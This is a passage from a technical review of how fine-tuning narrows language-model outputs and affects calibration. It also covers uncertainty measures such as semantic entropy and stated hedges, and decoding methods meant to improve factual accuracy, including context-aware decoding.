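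Their model uses the base model's probability for a response, $p_{\text{base}}(y)$, as a measure of how familiar the response $y$ is. The reward is then

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality and $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to familiarity. RLHF maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. The known solution to this problem multiplies each response's base probability by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. Inserting the reward turns the familiarity term into an extra power of $p_{\text{base}}$:

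$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} \;=\; p_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among responses of equal quality, the last factor is the same for all, which leaves the base model's distribution raised to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. This exponent acts like a temperature below 1 applied to whole responses.

If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2. In the first velatrin case, squaring raised the share of the bare claim from 40% to 56%. But that assumes raters see no difference in quality. If they value the qualifiers, the last factor favors the qualified claims, and a quality advantage of $0.65\beta$ would bring their share back to 60%. The formula therefore predicts less variety among equally good responses, but not whether the model will keep the qualifiers.

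Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and checked whether raters found the more familiar response more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 using one base model to measure familiarity and 0.65 using another. A response that was one standard deviation more familiar had 42% to 47% higher odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating. In four other preference datasets, one of them labelled by GPT-4, the preferred response was the more familiar one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs.

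Part of this may not be bias, since two equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, and clear text may also be more probable. The estimates also can't go straight into the formula, because they refer to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole response. For a response of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With $\beta = 0.1$, chosen here for illustration, the power would be about 1.06, not 6.7. The data are good evidence that raters favour familiar text, but they don't show that this preference is strong enough to explain most of the narrowing.

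### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling as a remedy. The prompt asks for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, along with their probabilities, so that even the most typical reply contains some variety. They tested it on poems with Tulu 3 70B, an open model with published versions from each training stage. After DPO, ordinary prompts retained 23.8% of the base model's diversity, and verbalized sampling retained 66.8%. Much of the variety therefore survives fine-tuning, though ordinary prompts rarely bring it out.

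Asking for a list with probabilities may cover few more correct answers than asking for a list alone. On 40 questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a US state", 100 responses to the ordinary prompt covered 10% of the correct answers on average. Lists covered 64%, and lists with probabilities covered 67%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers when asked for all of them and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

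Verbalized sampling did not reduce average accuracy on 300 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. The models' top answers were correct 31.0% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 32.9% with verbalized sampling, though Qwen3-235B dropped from 41.6% to 38.1%. On the questions with many correct answers, where verbalized sampling produced more varied responses, the share of correct responses fell from almost 100% to 96%.

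### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, give more extreme examples of collapse. They told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. At $T = 1$, it answered A in all 200 calls. The model correctly gave 70% and 30% when they asked for the distribution itself. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when they forbade 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

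The researchers measured how much probability would have to move to turn the model's answers into the requested distribution. Over five such tasks, the average was 52% when the model sampled one answer per call and 3% when it listed examples or stated the probabilities. Step-by-step reasoning barely helped, because the "random" number the model generated while reasoning was not random either.

The logits show why temperature can't correct this. On some prompts, the leading option is more than 14 nats ahead, a nat being one unit of difference between logits. The odds in favour of the leading option are

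$$\text{odds} = e^{\text{gap}/T} \qquad e^{14/1} \approx 1{,}200{,}000 \qquad e^{14/2} \approx 1{,}100$$

At $T = 1$, the second option would appear about once in 1.2 million calls. At $T = 2$, the highest value that the programming interface accepts, the odds against it are still about 1,100 to one. Odds of 70 to 30 would require a temperature of about 17, which would make most other text incoherent. The gap was smaller on a prompt with three options, at 3.75 nats, or odds of 43 to one at $T = 1$ and 6.5 to one at $T = 2$.

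These tasks are artificial, and Jang and colleagues exclude summarization and factual recall, where a user wants a good answer rather than a random draw. But the results show that a model can give the same answer every time and still be able to describe the alternatives, which is a problem for methods that infer confidence from agreement between samples.

Where higher temperatures do restore variety, they can also introduce errors. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, examined next-token distributions in 14 models. A few valid tokens typically hold most of the probability, and the long tail mixes valid and invalid tokens. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution, which makes both kinds of tail token more likely. Even if "65" is the model's most likely token after "adults over", a temperature high enough to vary the rest of the sentence could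 also change the age.

They also prove a limit for a simplified case in which all valid tokens rank above all invalid ones and probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If nearly every output must be valid, each step with a real choice at least roughly halves the effective share of valid outputs that sampling can reach, so at most about 0.1% is left after ten such steps.

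### Which training stages narrow outputs

Fine-tuned models gave less varied outputs than their base models in most comparisons, but the studies differ on which stage of fine-tuning is responsible. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including three summarization tasks. They drew 16 responses per prompt and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table combines their averages with results for Tulu 3 from Zhang and colleagues and for Olmo 2 from Yang and colleagues.

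| Model | Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Variety of meaning | −62% | −4% | +4% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Variety of meaning | −38% | −23% | −5% |
| Tulu 3 70B | Variety of meaning in poems | −54% | −22% | |
| Olmo 2 7B | Branching factor in stories | −42% | −21% | |
| Olmo 2 13B | Branching factor in stories | −15% | −26% | |

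Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss in four of the five cases, and DPO in the fifth. Jang and colleagues measured how well Olmo 2 7B followed a stated distribution, rather than how varied its stories were, and found that the two stages had about equal effects. The misplaced share of probability rose from 24% to 32% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 41% after DPO and 44% after reinforcement learning.

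The training data probably matter as much as the method. The Think model learned from the reasoning of only two other models. The Instruct model started from the Think model's supervised stage and then trained on more varied sources, which restored some of the lost variety. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model retained 93% on average. Jang and colleagues also found that extended training on code, without instructions, left a Qwen model about as good at sampling as before, so more training alone doesn't cause the collapse.

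The chat format may also contribute. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues report that the tokens marking the roles in a conversation make responses more alike, even at a high temperature.

Some of the variety lost in fine-tuning consists of wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of variety among all responses and among correct responses alone. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained when only correct responses were counted, so most of it was a loss of valid alternatives. On a set of programming problems, only 38% remained.

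### When models are too varied

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that mode collapse is not inevitable. They measured the ratio of the similarity between two of a model's responses to the similarity between two people's responses. If half of the people surveyed answer yes and half answer no, two of them chosen at random agree 50% of the time. If a model answers yes 90% of the time and no 10% of the time, two of its answers match 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), so its ratio is 0.82/0.5, or 1.64. A ratio above 1 means that the model's responses are too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means that they are too varied.

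The experiments covered four small chat models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Before further fine-tuning, three had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on survey questions. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' solutions were more varied than those of human programmers. Further supervised fine-tuning on human responses moved the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it.

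Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two agreement rates can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's distribution is from its target. If the divergence is 0.01, the rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. So supervised fine-tuning that matches its target closely enough must reproduce the target's variety.

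This is compatible with typicality bias, because preference training optimizes for high ratings rather than for reproducing a set of human responses, and more data doesn't remove a bias in the ratings. Matching human variety also wouldn't guarantee faithful summaries. If 70% of the summaries in the training data omitted the patients' age, a model that matched the data perfectly would omit it in 70% of its summaries.

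### Does narrowing remove qualifiers?

None of these studies separates lost variety from lost scope. Suppose a base model writes a qualified claim about velatrin 60% of the time and a bare one 40% of the time. Fine-tuning could raise either share to 95%. Both changes would cut the branching factor, calculated over these two options, from 1.96 to 1.22, but the model would overgeneralize 5% of the time if the qualified claim became dominant and 95% of the time if the bare claim did.

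Measures of meaning would probably also miss the omission of a qualifier such as "in adults over 65". Karouzos and colleagues compared numerical representations of whole responses, which would be almost identical for two summaries that differ only in that phrase. They also found that fine-tuned models often repeat the same content in different words. On story prompts, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Ten differently worded summaries could therefore all leave out the same qualifier.

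Fine-tuning could make a model either drop a source's qualifiers or keep them. Concentrating probability on the most likely whole responses favours the bare claim if the qualified claims are split among many wordings, and DPO reduced the Instruct model's variety most on summarization and code-reasoning tasks. However, a preference for familiar text would preserve the qualifiers if the source's own wording is the most probable continuation. Peters and Chin-Yee tested chat models without their base models, so their results can't settle the question.

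Researchers could use the published versions of Olmo 3 to test directly whether fine-tuning removes limits on the scope of claims. They could have the base model and the model from each later stage summarize the same abstracts many times at $T = 1$, then count how often the summaries keep each limit. If the count fell from stage to stage, fine-tuning would be removing limits before any decoding rule applied. If it stayed level or rose while the summaries became more alike, the narrowing would not be removing these limits.

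## Measurements of calibration and stated confidence

Fine-tuning can make a model give the same answer almost every time, whether or not that answer is right. A user who reads one answer therefore needs some other sign of how far to trust it. Token probabilities, agreement between repeated samples and hedges such as "probably" can all provide one, but decoding settings affect each differently.

### How to measure calibration

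To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by the model's confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40% | 100 | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| 40–60% | 200 | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| 60–80% | 300 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
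| 80–100% | 400 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here it is 10.2 percentage points, usually written as 0.102. The model is overconfident, because its accuracy is below its confidence in every bin.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The model in the table is right 61.8% of the time overall. If it gave every answer a confidence of 61.8%, its ECE would be zero, but a reader couldn't tell which answers to doubt. Separating right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination, and the usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty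 score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) gives an example of good calibration with poor discrimination. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, average entropy per token, used as a measure of uncertainty, had an ECE of 0.182. Fitting a curve that converts the scores into probabilities reduced the ECE to 0.021. But the AUROC of the original scores was only 0.599, and a curve that keeps the scores in the same order can't improve it.

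### One question, three answers

Suppose a calibrated model assigns probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% to three single-token answers to a question. Over many such questions, the first answer is right 60% of the time, the second 25% and the third 15%.

Greedy decoding always returns the most likely answer, which is right 60% of the time, without indicating any uncertainty. Sampling once at $T = 1$ is right only 44.5% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.15^2$). Sampling many times shows how much the answers vary, and taking the most common one is again right 60% of the time.

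| Temperature | Share of samples for each answer | Accuracy of one sample | Apparent confidence in the first answer | Accuracy of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 0 / 0% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 81 / 14 / 5% | 53% | 81% | 60% |
| 1 | 60 / 25 / 15% | 44.5% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 47 / 30 / 23% | 39% | 47% | 60% |

At $T = 0.5$, 81% of the samples give the first answer, which suggests 81% confidence, but that answer is still right only 60% of the time. A low temperature therefore makes a single sample more accurate but makes agreement between samples a worse guide to accuracy.

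### Probabilities, samples and words

People use "temperature" for two operations. One changes which text the model generates. The other, temperature scaling, changes only the probabilities used to report confidence. Suppose fine-tuning had turned the 60, 25 and 15% into 81, 14 and 5%. Dividing the logits by 2 would restore the original figures, so the reported confidence would match the accuracy again. The text, which could still come from greedy decoding, would not change.

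According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), OpenAI's programming interface and vLLM, a program for running models, typically return probabilities computed at $T = 1$, regardless of the temperature used to select the tokens. A developer can therefore use greedy decoding and still see, for example, that the chosen token had a probability of 60%.

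Reading the probabilities can also take much less computation than sampling. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) describes a model choosing between Pampers and Huggies diapers. If a price cut raises the probability of Pampers from 49% to 51%, greedy decoding switches from Huggies to Pampers. If it raises the probability from 1% to 49%, greedy decoding still picks Huggies, although the probability has changed far more.

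Sun and Zhang prove that the probabilities at the token that settles the choice match, on average, the frequencies of choices sampled repeatedly at $T = 1$ without truncation. These probabilities vary less from run to run than the sampled choices do, and in a simulated shopping study they gave sufficiently accurate estimates with about a twentieth of the computation. An estimate can still take several runs, because the words before the choice can differ and shift the probabilities. The method also needs a fixed set of options, so it doesn't apply directly to a free-text summary.

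A verbal statement of confidence, such as "I'm 90% sure", is generated text, and the number need not match the probability of the answer. When Liu had a model judge its own answers to TruthfulQA, it called 89.7% of them true, although only 41.9% were correct. The judgements detected errors with an AUROC of 0.427, which is worse than chance.

### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

The usual early references on this subject are *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) cites both for the finding that calibration often gets worse after training such as RLHF. Much of the early work used multiple-choice questions, where a single token is the whole answer. In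 free text, an answer's probability is split among its possible wordings, so token probabilities don't directly give the model's confidence in the answer.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration over meanings instead. They drew 50 responses to each question at $T = 1$ and grouped those with the same answer. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

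Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a few words or a full sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they were less accurate. Many fine-tuned chat models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident. In a comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models, the base model and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one also trained with DPO.

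Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by what each kind of training rewards. Suppose a base model gives 70% of its probability to the various wordings of one answer, but answers given that probability are right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of those wordings would improve the model's text predictions, so ordinary training should already have done so. Preference training has a different objective, and the theory gives no reason to expect calibration from it.

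The explanation also requires that the model can predict, before its first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer. Step-by-step reasoning breaks this condition because the answer depends on reasoning the model has not yet generated. On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer to the school-level problems was almost always right, but it was often not much more common than the others. Chat models that reasoned were underconfident on the school-level problems and overconfident on harder ones.

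The theory covers only questions that resemble the training data in the relevant way. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions can make a false answer likely. Kalai and Vempala proved that even a well-calibrated model produces some false statements. Its confidence still indicates how often to expect them.

For a calibrated base model, sampling below $T = 1$ should create overconfidence, as in the three-answer example. An overconfident chat model may need a different temperature. For each of three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Lamb and colleagues chose the temperature that made the model's probabilities fit a separate set of questions with known answers. They then sampled at that temperature and grouped the answers by meaning.

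The fitted temperature improved calibration and discrimination compared with fixed settings such as 0.5. It also did better than more complex methods, including one that sets a separate temperature for every token. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the complex methods fit filler words too closely, while a single temperature must reflect the uncertainty of the whole answer. They tested only short answers to questions, so the results may not carry over to summaries.

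### Detecting errors with semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is a widely used uncertainty score based on disagreement between samples. A program samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$. If three groups contain 60%, 25% and 15% of the samples, the semantic entropy is 0.94. It is zero if all the samples agree, and 2.30 if ten samples have ten different meanings. Different wordings of the same answer don't raise semantic entropy, but they do raise the entropy of individual tokens.

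The method usually combines two decoding settings. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes a version in which a program generates one answer at $T = 0$, checks whether it is right, and computes the uncertainty score from separate samples at a high temperature. A deployed system could show users the $T = 0$ answer and sample others in the background to decide whether to add a warning. Sampling the background answers at $T = 0.5$ would lower the semantic entropy in the three-answer example from 0.94 to 0.60.

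A lower score for every question doesn't necessarily make detection worse, because AUROC depends only on which questions score higher than others. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), semantic entropy detected a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model's errors on trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.816 at $T = 0.6$, 0.826 at $T = 0.8$ and 0.821 at $T = 1$. The method can therefore work well on a fine-tuned model, and temperature hardly mattered within this range.

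### When every sample agrees

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. Liu measured how often chat models give the same answer in every sample, mostly using Qwen3-14B. At $T = 1$, all ten samples fell into a single group for 40% of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA. For example, all ten answers about swallowing watermelon seeds stated that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly.

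On these questions, semantic entropy is by definition zero for both right and wrong answers, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The entropy of the tokens within one greedy answer had an AUROC of 0.603, only slightly better than chance. Over all 790 questions, the AUROC was 0.548 for semantic entropy and 0.599 for token entropy.

Raising the temperature reduced the repetition but did not remove it. In a test of only 50 questions with five samples each, 31 questions (62%) had a single group at $T = 0.3$ and 19 (38%) did at $T = 1.5$. In a larger comparison of 200 questions with ten samples each, the share was 30% at $T = 0.7$ and 28.5% at $T = 1$.

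The 40% figure depends heavily on how the program groups the answers:

| Grouping method | Questions | Share with a single group |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of letter pairs | 790 | 40% |
| Overlap of letter pairs | 200 | 28.5% |
| Similarity of numerical representations (embeddings) | 790 | 79% |
| Each answer must imply the other | 200 | 6–9% |

The last method is the standard one for semantic entropy. It may be too strict, because two answers with the same main point may not imply each other if their details differ. The embedding method may be too loose. A stricter similarity threshold should leave fewer questions with a single group, but Liu reports that the share of such questions rose from 28% to 55% as the threshold for letter pairs increased from 0.3 to 0.5. With embeddings, the share rose in one experiment and fell in another.

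The share also depends on answer length. The main experiment cut answers off at 40 tokens. On 50 questions, the share fell from 32% at that limit to 10% at 100 tokens and 8% at 200. Longer answers can differ in wording in more places, so this drop doesn't prove that they differ in their main point.

The models also differed widely. The next table uses letter pairs and the same 200 questions throughout.

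| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | | | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | | | 1.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

Liu attributes the repetition mainly to DPO, but the evidence is weak. Zephyr's increase from 1.5% to 4.0% is a difference of five questions, and its average number of groups fell by about the same amount during supervised fine-tuning as during DPO. The difference between Qwen's base and chat models is much larger, and the same grouping method was used for both.

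Liu, the sole author, ran small, compressed models on a desktop computer, so a replication would be valuable. The results are good evidence that some chat models answer so consistently that comparing samples doesn't reveal their errors, but they don't establish that the 40% figure holds for chat models in general. TruthfulQA may also be an unusually hard test for semantic entropy, since a model can repeat the same popular misconception in every sample. That could explain much of the gap between the AUROC of 0.55 on TruthfulQA and 0.82 on the trivia questions.

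### Higher temperatures do not reliably improve detection

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested error detection on seven sets of questions and documents with four models, including GPT-5.4. The share of wrong answers whose samples all formed one group ranged from 39% to 99%. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, so it was a weak detector at best.

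They also varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally produced more disagreement between samples but did not consistently improve detection. The clearest figures come from classifiers that combined disagreement with token probabilities. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, their average AUROC rose from 0.634 at $T = 0.5$ to 0.706 at $T = 1.2$. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, it fell from 0.700 to 0.461.

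Sampled answers can disagree for reasons other than error. In AmbigQA, for example, 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers to a question about how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A higher temperature can produce more of these valid alternatives, or add random variation, without making wrong answers easier to identify.

The 99% figure comes from summaries of invented financial texts. Pawar and colleagues had a model write the texts to provoke ten kinds of error, including losses of scope such as overgeneralization and omitted qualifiers. One example of a narrow claim was that adoption of digital advice tools rose 12% in one quarter among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region, which a summary might shorten to "adoption rose 12%."

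When a summary was wrong, the ten samples almost always counted as having the same meaning, so standard semantic entropy would not detect the missing qualifier. The ten samples may not all have contained the same error, because the program compared embeddings of whole summaries, which can miss a lost qualifier. A variant that uses the degree of similarity instead of sorting summaries into groups had an AUROC of 0.750 with GPT-5.4, but only 0.468 with the older GPT-4.1-mini.

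### Whether hedges match the model's uncertainty

A hedge in a single greedy answer could show the reader how much the model's answers would vary under repeated sampling. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured the gap between how decisive an answer sounds and how consistently the model gives it, and found that models of the time matched the two poorly.

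Yona and colleagues also introduced a score that averages this match equally over all levels of confidence, so that a model that is usually confident can't score well without ever hedging. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. If the match is one minus the gap, these scores are only somewhat better than the 0.5 a model would get by never hedging. That model's match at each level would equal its confidence, and the levels average 50%.

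Fine-tuning can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its sampled confidence. Eikema and colleagues choose a hedge to suit the model's sampled confidence in each claim, insert it into the answer and train the model on the result. They aim to change how the model expresses its claims without changing how often it makes them. If this works, greedy decoding can return the most likely answer, suitably hedged.

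*MetaFaith* (2025) compares prompts that might achieve the same thing without further training. It used beam search to obtain the alternative answers, which can complicate the measurement. In the three-answer example, a beam width of 3 would return each answer once, however likely it was, so each answer must be weighted by its probability for the shares to reflect the model's uncertainty.

A model might use hedges consistently but not in the way people do. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They calculated each model's average confidence in the claims it made with each hedge, and treated that average as the hedge's meaning for that model. For example, "I think" meant 70% if the model's average confidence in claims with "I think" was 70%. They then checked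 whether these meanings held for new questions.

On new questions from the same dataset, the model's confidence differed from the hedge's usual meaning by 8 to 16 percentage points on average. On other datasets, it differed by 12 to 29 points. For Qwen3-32B, the order of the hedges had a correlation of 0.27 between datasets. The correlation was 0.88 when the absence of a hedge was counted as one of the expressions. For this model, the presence of a hedge is therefore more informative than the choice between "perhaps" and "probably".

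These studies did not compare the hedges in a model's own answers at different temperatures. The common-phrasing hypothesis predicts that a lower temperature would make hedges rarer, but no one has measured this directly.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, varied the temperature from 0 to 0.9 in a related task. They gave nine models lists of 100 probability estimates for events such as floods or cancer. The models chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how certain the estimates were.

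For most models, a higher temperature slightly improved calibration, which here means that higher numbers received stronger phrases. But it made the models much less consistent when given the same numbers again. The scoring may explain part of the improvement, because it penalized models for leaving phrases unused, and more random choices tend to use more of the phrases. The models were given the numbers, so the test doesn't show whether a higher temperature improves how they express their own uncertainty.

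Unlike the other models, GPT-5.4 gave stable results at every temperature and always chose the same phrase for the same input. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, where it kept to a few moderate phrases. Supplying the correct summary statistics did not help, which suggests that the difficulty is in choosing the words rather than reading the numbers.

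## Experiments with decoding methods designed to improve accuracy

Changing the temperature can't move a right answer from second to first in the model's ranking. Some newer decoding methods can, because they use more than the final probabilities. For example, some compare the model's predictions with and without a source document, while others draw several answers and keep what they have in common. The original papers mostly reported large gains, but several of those gains shrank or disappeared when other researchers tested newer models. Hardly any of the tests checked whether the text kept the limits of a claim.

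### Less randomness later in the sentence

Factual-nucleus sampling is a variant of top-p sampling. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, start from the idea that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. After "Samuel Witwer's father is", many continuations are grammatical but few are true, and one of their models invented "a Lutheran minister". Their method therefore lowers $p$ with every token and resets it at the start of each sentence:

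$$p_t = \max(\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1})$$

Here $t$ is the token's position in the sentence, $\lambda$ sets how fast $p$ falls, and $\omega$ is the lower limit on $p$. With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, decoding draws the first token from the top 90% of the probability, the fifth from the top 59%, and the twelfth and later tokens from the top 30%.

Lee and colleagues had base models continue sentences such as "One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath" and compared the continuations with Wikipedia. The table shows results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

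| Decoding | Names and similar details not in the Wikipedia article | Continuations that Wikipedia supports | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 33.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 10.1% | 7.1% |

The gap between greedy decoding and top-p supports the unlikely-token hypothesis, at least for base models writing freely. Factual-nucleus sampling is almost as accurate as greedy decoding and much less repetitive. Changing the training helped more. With the same decoding settings, the share of unsupported details fell from 42.1% to 23.6% when the researchers trained the model further on Wikipedia and also put the article's title before each sentence and had the model learn only from the second half of sentences. The further training on Wikipedia alone made almost no difference.

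These measures can't detect a missing qualifier, and factual-nucleus sampling could make such omissions more or less likely. Suppose that after "Velatrin lowers blood pressure" the model assigns a probability of 55% to a full stop and 45% to "in", which would begin a qualifier. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ adds the qualifier 45% of the time. Factual-nucleus sampling never adds it once $p$ has fallen below 0.55, which happens at the sixth token. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would always add the qualifier from that point. None of the newer comparisons below includes this method, so its value for current chat models is unclear.

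### Subtracting what the model expects without the source

Models sometimes answer from memory even when a document in the prompt contradicts them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, give the example of a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina had won, LLaMA, a 2023 model from Meta, still answered "Two". Their remedy, context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the document at each step and combines the two sets of logits:

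$$z = (1 + \alpha)\, z_{\text{with}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{without}}$$

Before rescaling, this gives each token a weight of $p_{\text{with}} \times (p_{\text{with}}/p_{\text{without}})^{\alpha}$, which favours tokens that the document makes more likely. When $\alpha = 0$, the method is the same as ordinary decoding.

In principle, this directly remedies the problem described by the common-phrasing hypothesis, because the model predicts stock phrasing when it lacks the source. Suppose the model, with the velatrin trial in the prompt, ends the sentence after "blood pressure" 60% of the time and continues with "in" 40% of the time. Without the trial, the figures are 90% and 10%. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability of "in" rises from 40% to 62%, so even greedy decoding would add a qualifier. However, the method can suppress a qualifier that the model would have been just as likely to write without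 the source.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models on two sets of news articles. With the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, an automatic score for factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on one set and from 47.7 to 66.4 on the other. They used top-p sampling both with and without the method, which may exaggerate the benefit. If the model gave every token the same probability without the document, the formula would only lower the temperature to $1/(1+\alpha)$, or 0.67 here. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) found that greedy decoding and beam search generally produce fewer hallucinations than sampling, so ordinary greedy decoding might have achieved part of the gain.

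The researchers did use greedy decoding for NQ-Swap, a set of questions about documents in which the correct name has been replaced with a random one. LLaMA's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 11B already followed the documents much better and improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%.

In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) repeated the comparison on three newer chat models, using greedy decoding throughout. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the answers were right. Each cell of the table gives the figure for ordinary decoding with the document first, then the figure for context-aware decoding.

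| Model | Average accuracy on ten question sets | NQ-Swap only | Faithfulness of dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.4% / 65.7% | 62.2% / 64.0% | 74.8 / 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.7% / 61.2% | 64.8% / 71.0% | 78.8 / 81.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 75.3% / 70.4% | 62.0% / 63.9% | 68.9 / 64.6 |

The gain on NQ-Swap remained but was much smaller, and accuracy fell on all nine other question sets for every model. The results looked better under exact-match scoring, which requires the same words as the reference answer. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller Llama's accuracy rose from 18.4% to 27.2% under exact-match scoring but fell from 54.4% to 49.1% when scored by the judge.

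One of the failures was on a question about the second actor to play Dumbledore. The passage named Michael Gambon, and with ordinary decoding the model gave this answer with or without the passage. With context-aware decoding, it answered "Richard Harris", the first actor. The likely reason is that the subtraction penalizes answers that already had a high probability without the passage, so a less probable name can score higher.

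Tao and Agrawal's method mostly avoids subtraction. For each token, it chooses between the predictions with and without the document, and it uses a contrast between them for only 1% to 2% of tokens. The method produced the most faithful summaries with all three models. But the faithfulness score measures only whether the source supports what a summary says, so it doesn't detect omissions. Whether context-aware decoding preserves qualifiers, as the velatrin example suggests it could, is therefore still untested.

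### Contrasting the layers of the network

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", works without a document. A Transformer passes text through a stack of layers and normally computes next-token probabilities from only the last one, but they can also be computed from an earlier layer. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) argue in *DoLa* that early layers favour plausible words and later layers add factual knowledge. In their example, the wrong answer "Seattle" is about equally likely at every layer, while the right answer, "Olympia", becomes more likely in the later ones.

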